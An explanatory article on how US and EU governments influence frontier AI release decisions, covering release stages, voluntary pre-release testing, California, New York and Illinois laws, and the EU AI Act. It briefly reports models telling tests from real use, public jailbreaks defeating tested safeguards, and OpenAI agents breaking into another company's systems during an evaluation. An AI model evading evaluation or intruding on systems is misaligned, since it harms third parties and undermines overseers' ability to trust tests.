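# Who decides on the release of frontier AI models: government responses in the United States and Europe

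## What a release decision is and who can influence it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies, most of them in the United States, build such models. The release decision is a company's choice of when to make a finished model available, to whom, in what form and with what safeguards. This decision matters outside the company because a model that can help a hospital find and fix a flaw in its software can also help an attacker find that flaw. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have tried to influence release decisions, with very different legal powers.

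By default, companies decide how to release their models. Solaiman observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the organisations developing AI systems largely determine how those systems reach the public, and that no standards body existed to define a responsible release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly. Some proposals would move the decision elsewhere. For example, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, administer the tiers of access.

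### What a company can hand over

After training a model, a company has a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run, study or change the model.

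A company can let people use a model without giving them its weights. It keeps the weights on servers it controls and answers requests over the internet, through either an application such as a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive the answers.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks: training that makes it refuse certain requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of how people use it. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, often by wording a request cleverly. Developers have become better at resisting jailbreaks, but Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. Safeguards are part of the release decision because most of them can be separated from the model's abilities,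 so a developer can offer the same underlying model to employees with few restrictions and to the public with many.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues list seven, partly because they separate customers who can only query a model from those who can also train it further through the API. Neither scheme gives government testing a level of its own. Five stages are more useful for examining who decides: internal use, government testing, restricted access, general access over the internet, and downloadable weights. A model may skip some stages, and many models never reach downloadable weights.

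Internal use begins as soon as the developer's own staff use the model for work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and distinguish it from development, when the model exists but is not yet used for work. Internal deployment matters because employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the model may have permission to change the company's code or start training other models. Kwon and Casper cite the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. Outsiders see almost none of this beyond what the company chooses to disclose, because internal use does not generate the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public product does.

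In government testing, officials or government scientists get access to a model before the public does. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for ways around the safeguards. Their results are imperfect evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability. This testing is called pre-release review when it happens before a model is generally available, whether or not the government can stop the release.

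Restricted access makes the model available only to chosen organisations. The developer can check who they are, agree with them on what they may do, keep logs and revoke access. But Solaiman points out that approved users can share a screen or a password with people the developer never approved.

General access over the internet opens the model to the public or to any paying customer, usually under terms of use. The developer keeps the weights, so it can still limit how many requests a customer sends and look for suspicious patterns, but it can no longer know who most of its users are.

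At the last stage the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and the model is then called "open-weight". ("Open source" usually also implies published training code and permissive licence terms.) Bengio and colleagues give good reasons for doing this. A clinic can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to another company, speakers of a small language can adapt it, and independent researchers can look for faults. But anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards by training the model further, and nobody monitors what happens on a private computer.

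Through the first four stages, the developer can switch the model off, cut off a single customer, or repair a weak safeguard for everyone at once. But even after the model is withdrawn, a user who has already obtained working attack code still has it, and a rival who has trained a smaller model on the original model's answers (a technique called distillation) still has the smaller model.

Publishing weights is irreversible. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy someone else has kept. Developers also cannot make people who downloaded a faulty version install a corrected one. They therefore have a reason to release in steps and learn from the reversible steps before taking the irreversible one. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps in 2019, publishing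 four sizes of increasing power over nine months and studying possible harms in between. A leak can defeat such a plan. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Theft would also put weights beyond the developer's control, without any release decision. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

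### Four kinds of government influence

A government that wants to influence release decisions can ask developers for a say, require them to provide information, intervene after release, or require them to get its permission first.

A government can ask developers to cooperate through a voluntary agreement. NIST, the US standards institute, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which government scientists evaluate models before deployment. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also offers developers a voluntary framework for giving the government early access, and rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Developers may decline to take part, and those that do take part may release their models whatever the testers find. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility that officials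 could use early review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. This concern is about what could happen and does not show that it has happened, but it is reasonable when the same government can be a company's customer and its regulator.

Binding disclosure duties require a company to share information, but not to delay a release. A law may require a developer to publish how it manages severe risks, report serious incidents, or explain its reasons for going ahead with a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities of models they use internally, how staff use them, the safety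 measures in place and who is responsible for oversight. Developers would make some of this information public and give some to regulators in confidence.

Disclosure changes a release decision only indirectly, when a company would rather fix a problem than report it or when someone else acts on what it reports. Its influence also depends on the reports being accurate. Kwon and Casper note that the main US state laws of 2025 give officials summaries of risk assessments instead of the underlying test data, and no independent way to check them.

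A power to restrict or withdraw a model after release is stronger because the government can overrule the company, though only once the public already has the model. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the European Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, it can also restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. Such an order works well when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can comply within hours. If the weights are downloadable, the Commission can end official distribution and punish the company, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

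Approval before release reverses that order. The company must apply, and it cannot lawfully release its product without a favourable decision. Medicines are the usual comparison. In the United States, as Kwon and Casper note, drug companies have to submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing. Tech Policy Press reported that some US officials had likened their plans for frontier models to an "FDA for AI", although the executive order excludes such a system. Export controls are a narrower form of prior approval. Where they apply, a company needs a licence before it sends controlled technology to foreign recipients, even if it may sell freely at home.

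The four kinds differ most where a release is irreversible. If a model is hosted, a government with a good power of withdrawal can correct a mistake, though it can't undo harm that has already happened. Downloadable weights cannot be recalled, so a government that wants to be able to block their release needs the power to do so beforehand. Approval is the only one of the four that guarantees this power. It also requires the most from the government's own testers, who would have to judge a model's dangers before it had been widely used.

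### Authority over the developer and authority over the product

A government can use these tools only where it has jurisdiction. It has jurisdiction over companies established on its territory and over products offered there, wherever their makers are based.

Suppose a developer has its offices, staff and computers in California and sells access to its model in Paris. The US federal government and, within limits, the state of California can regulate the developer itself, and its managers must obey their orders. Both governments can impose duties on the developer before anyone outside the company has used the model, and in principle they can forbid its release anywhere in the world.

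The EU's authority over the developer comes mainly from the developer's customers in Paris. The EU can set conditions for offering the model in Europe and penalise the developer for breaking them, including with fines based on its worldwide turnover. But if the developer decides not to sell in Europe, the EU loses most of that authority and cannot readily order the company to serve customers there. Nor would EU rules restore access if the US government forbade the sale. European influence therefore depends heavily on how much the developer wants to sell in Europe.

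Timing adds to the imbalance. Kwon and Casper trace much of AI regulation to product law, in which duties begin when something enters the market. The AI Act largely follows that pattern. Most of its duties for models start when a provider places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of business. While the Californian developer is only using its model internally, European officials may have no clear right to ask about it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the Act's application to that stage as an open question. US authorities clearly have jurisdiction over the company, but it is uncertain whether any statute requires them to act.

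### The public bodies involved

Six bodies do most of the testing, advising and enforcing, and few of them can stop a release:

- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with developers. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.
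- **The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)**, also in the Commerce Department, administers US export controls on commercial technology with military uses.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** is the US signals-intelligence agency, whose director decides under Executive Order 14409 which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- **The AI Office** is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models; the European Commission lists evaluations, requests for information and sanctions among the powers behind its work.
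- **ENISA**, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises EU institutions and member states on digital security and does not license AI models.
- **The UK AI Security Institute** is, in the AI Security Institute's own description, a research organisation within the British government; it studies and tests advanced models but is not a regulator.

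## Voluntary testing and state laws in the United States, 2023 to 2025

In mid-2023 the United States had no federal law written for frontier models, so the White House asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. Seven agreed in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

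The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the companies' eight commitments. The one closest to the release decision was to red-team every major public release, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to learn what harm it could do. The companies would use both outside experts and their own staff, and would check especially whether a model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, assist with hacking, or copy itself. They also promised to publish a report with each significant release, describing the safety tests and the model's limitations, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. The remaining commitments covered information sharing, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, and research.

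The eight commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4 or its contemporaries. None of them gave officials access to a model before its public release. Claims Journal (2023) noted that they also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". By December 2026, Congress had still not passed binding rules to replace them.

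### A duty to report: Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to impose a reporting duty within 90 days. It fell on any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful general-purpose model with both civilian and dangerous uses, or showing an intent to develop one. Such a company had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis:

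- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

To impose a duty like this, a president needs a power that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act, reasoning that the government had to verify the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI for national defence and critical infrastructure. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, criticised this use of what it called a Cold War-era law, arguing that broader worries had driven the order, including algorithmic discrimination and job losses. That is a fair description of the order as a whole, but less so of section 4.2, which required reporting of test results on biological weapons,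 software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order's reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single arithmetical steps such as additions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if they could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Training computation is a rough measure of danger, but a company knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, so it can be used to trigger early reporting.

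Section 4.2 gave the government a right to information about frontier models but did not allow it to delay their release, and it contained no provision for responding to alarming test results.

### Testing by agreement

After the order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set out how the institute would get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the company would also work together on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart.

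Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these memoranda were not legally binding. Under them, the government could give advice and got early access to models it could not otherwise have examined, but it had no enforceable right to that access and no power to require changes or stop a release.

The American and British AI safety institutes, for example, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. Their staff had the model for a limited period, gave Anthropic their findings before the release, and published them on 19 November. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two institutes had shared results of parallel testing before a release.

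NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. The testers asked the model questions with known answers. They also ran it as an agent, giving it a task and software tools in a virtual environment and letting it work until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Experts watched it work, and others tried to jailbreak it. The institutes compared it with three models that were already public: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

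For its biology tests, the American institute drew on LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research. According to the institutes' joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the model scored significantly below human experts in every category except reading tables. But when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biological findings.

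The new model's hacking results were close to those of the older models. It solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. In a British set of 47 challenges, most of them private, it solved 36% at "apprentice" level, against 29%. It did somewhat better than the older models at AI development. On tasks that required improving a machine-learning model, where 100% stood for the best improvement humans had achieved, it averaged 57%, against 48%.

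Publicly available jailbreaks usually defeated the version of the safeguards that the American institute tested, and the British testers could routinely get round it.

Anthropic had these findings before it released the model, but the agreement did not require it to wait. A regulator with a veto might still have allowed the release. The institutes noted that the weakness was consistent with earlier research on other systems, and the model's dangerous abilities were not far ahead of those of models anyone could already buy. The technical report also warned against treating its results as a sign that the model was or was not "safe or appropriate for release". The testing period was short, the testers spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and real users would probably find more jailbreaks. To decide on releases, a government would have needed longer and better tests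 as well as the legal power.

In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint evaluation, this time of OpenAI's o1. It covered biology, hacking and AI development but not safeguards.

### The order goes, the testing stays

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Joe Biden issued it. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, which any president could end because it rested on a presidential order.

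In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced that the testing institute would continue as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to study foreign systems for hidden backdoors.

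CAISI's method hardly changed. It remained within NIST and continued to test models under voluntary agreements, which it extended to further developers in May 2026. The Biden administration had described this arrangement with the companies as a step towards binding rules. The Trump administration, which disagreed with its predecessor on most other AI policy, kept the arrangement but dropped that ambition.

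### California: a veto and then a narrower law

California tried to go further while the federal order was still in force. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue. Developers would still have made the first judgement about whether a model posed such a risk, but a court could have overruled them.

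Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, says he was concerned that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Critics also argued that a fixed threshold would become outdated, since it might come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reached dangerous abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

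Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt his next bill around its advice. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* uses the group's phrase "trust, but verify" to describe the new approach. Newsom signed the bill, Senate Bill 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

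SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is a company that trains models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*, so the law kept the contested threshold. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenues over $500 million.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Such an incident could involve, for example, a model's help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

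A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the contents: the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in the "system card" that leading companies already tend to publish with a model. The state does not review the report before release.

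The law also covers models that are never released to the public. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

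A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

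Commentators on the law disagree mainly about whether requiring companies to disclose information is enough. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. They argue that a government should first make companies produce evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On the other side, Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill and led to the removal of safety and liability provisions.

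The first serious test of SB 53 went poorly for the law's supporters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation, and California later sued over the episode. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not cover it and reported Wiener's view that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. The statute defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A law meant to gather early evidence will miss much of it if companies need not report near misses. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

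### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace all of it with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*), before she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, reached a compromise. She signed the original on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

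Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, bringing it close to California's SB 53. The original act covered companies based on their spending on computing. The final version uses California's $500 million revenue threshold, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes two tiers of duties, under which large developers must publish a risk framework and follow it. The rules on disclosures at release and on internal use also follow California's.

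New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the state can tighten the requirements without a new statute. AlgeriaTech gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to MultiState, those penalties are lower than in the original proposal, and the final act lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protection that earlier drafts contained. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet binding as of early December 2026.

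Illinois restored the audits in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act resembles the other two state laws but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This partly answers the complaint that officials have to take a developer's word for what its tests found. The act takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

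Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), too large a share for a developer to give up easily. OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. None of the three laws requires developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

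### The federal attempt to displace state laws

The Trump administration opposed state laws of this kind. A proposed federal moratorium on them failed in Congress in mid-2025. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of avoiding "50 discordant State ones".

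The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum from the Attorney General dated 9 January, repeats the administration's arguments that American companies need freedom to innovate if the country is to dominate AI, and that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, above all for start-ups. The burden on start-ups is a weak objection to the frontier laws, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection to differing state rules is stronger, since large developers will face different deadlines for reporting incidents in California and New York from January 2027, and an audit in Illinois from January 2028. But the three laws are so alike that a company could meet most of their requirements with one set of documents.

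An executive order cannot cancel a state law. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must identify a law and refer it to the Justice Department, which must then sue and get a court to block it. Commerce was due to publish its list of "onerous" laws by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

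The first case came in April and did not concern frontier releases. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the Justice Department joined a suit by the AI developer xAI to block a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, believed this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Even a complete victory on that ground would have little effect on SB 53, which requires companies to publish risk assessments and has no rules on discrimination.

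In August 2026, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still treated a legal challenge to the frontier laws as a possibility. Congress could displace these laws far more securely than a lawsuit could. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it by early December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that California's legislators were already proposing stricter rules by then.

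## How the EU's AI Act reaches models built in the United States, 2024 to 2025

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. American developers of frontier models have been subject to its duties for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, five months before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Amendments in July 2026 mainly postponed and simplified the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the threshold and the main duties for models did not change.

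The Act treats models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained component, such as GPT-4o, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The rest of this section is mostly about models, because the Act's rules for frontier developers apply to them.

### Supplying a model to Europe

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, whether the provider is based in Paris or in San Francisco. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it. The Act applies regardless of where the company trained the model or keeps its servers.

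Article 2 of the Act also covers providers and users of AI systems outside the EU if people in the Union use the system's output, but it has no such clause for models. If a bank in New York uses an American model and emails the resulting analysis to a client in Milan, the bank may have duties as the user of a system, but the email does not make the model's developer a provider in Europe.

The definitions leave some doubt about what counts as a supply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, give nine examples of placing a model on the market. They include offering it to Europeans through an API, a cloud service, a web chatbot or a mobile app, uploading the weights for download, and copying the model onto a customer's own machines. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the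 European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that reads the Act more narrowly may have to defend its reading in court.

The most contentious example is internal use. Recital 97 of the adopted Act (European Union, 2024) exempts developers from the model duties when they use their own models for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Recitals are numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles and help courts interpret them, but cannot override them. The Commission's guidelines add the converse, treating a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to serving third parties or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

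That step is open to challenge because a model that falls outside the exception does not automatically meet the definition of placing on the market. The definition requires a supply, and a company that uses its own model internally supplies it to nobody. A court might accept the Commission's reading because the recital's conditions would otherwise have no effect, or reject it because a recital cannot broaden an article. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the scope of that exclusion was in dispute by the second half of 2026.

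### The duties in order

The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk. Under the Act, this risk is specific to the most advanced models and arises when they could significantly affect the EU market, either because they reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

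In its guidelines, the European Commission counts more than the main training run towards a model's cumulative training computation. It includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer then discarded. It excludes testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which the developer distilled this one. The last exclusion is a weakness, because a distilled model can inherit much of the larger model's ability while its own count stays low. The Commission can remedy this only by designating the distilled model as one with systemic risk.

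The people who led the drafting of the Code of Practice, a companion document to the Act, had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they doubted that the 10^25 threshold would keep the group that small.

The provider's first duty is **notification**, which is often due before the model exists. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since a company has to reserve its chips in advance, the Commission expects it to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts and to report the estimate and its method. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason,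 because in its view a dangerous model with good filters still counts as a model with systemic risk, and its provider must keep assessing it.

Before placing the model on the market, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative established in the Union. The representative checks that the required documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives European officials a contact within their jurisdiction, but it has no control over the model.

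Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

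- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The Commission interprets reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53 in one respect. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The AI Office wants developers to report serious security breaches involving the model even if no one is killed or injured, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

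The Act does not require providers to get approval before releasing a model. A provider notifies the Commission, documents its model and assesses the risks, and then decides itself whether to release the model. The Act sets no waiting period after notification. According to the European Union's amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), some high-risk systems under the Act need a prior assessment by an independent body, but Article 55 contains no such step for models.

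The Commission also could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of that detail. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the code is voluntary and 13 independent experts drew it up. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping their documentation up to date and giving it to the AI Office on request.

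The remaining chapter, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk and affects release decisions most directly. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each signatory to write a framework setting out in advance how it will assess risks and which levels it will accept. The signatory must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It commits to proceeding with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or holding the model back.

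The signatory also writes a Model Report, the nearest thing in European law to a pre-release file. The report describes the model, gives the results of the risk assessment and explains why the company considers the release justified. The AI Office must receive it by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay, so the AI Office might not see the full report until three weeks after the public has started using the model. Even a report that is on time can arrive on release day, which leaves officials no time to object beforehand.

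The deadlines for reporting incidents also become more specific. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter's requirements apply whenever a company makes a major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating an old one. The company sets its own standard of acceptable risk, but the AI Office can question that standard, and if it is too loose, the company's framework may not satisfy Article 55.

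Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow it, and may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have carried out. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in other ways, such as a point-by-point comparison of their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. But under the EU's amending regulation, codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, so a signatory can follow the Code and still breach the Act. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid throughout the Union, so the Code remains voluntary.

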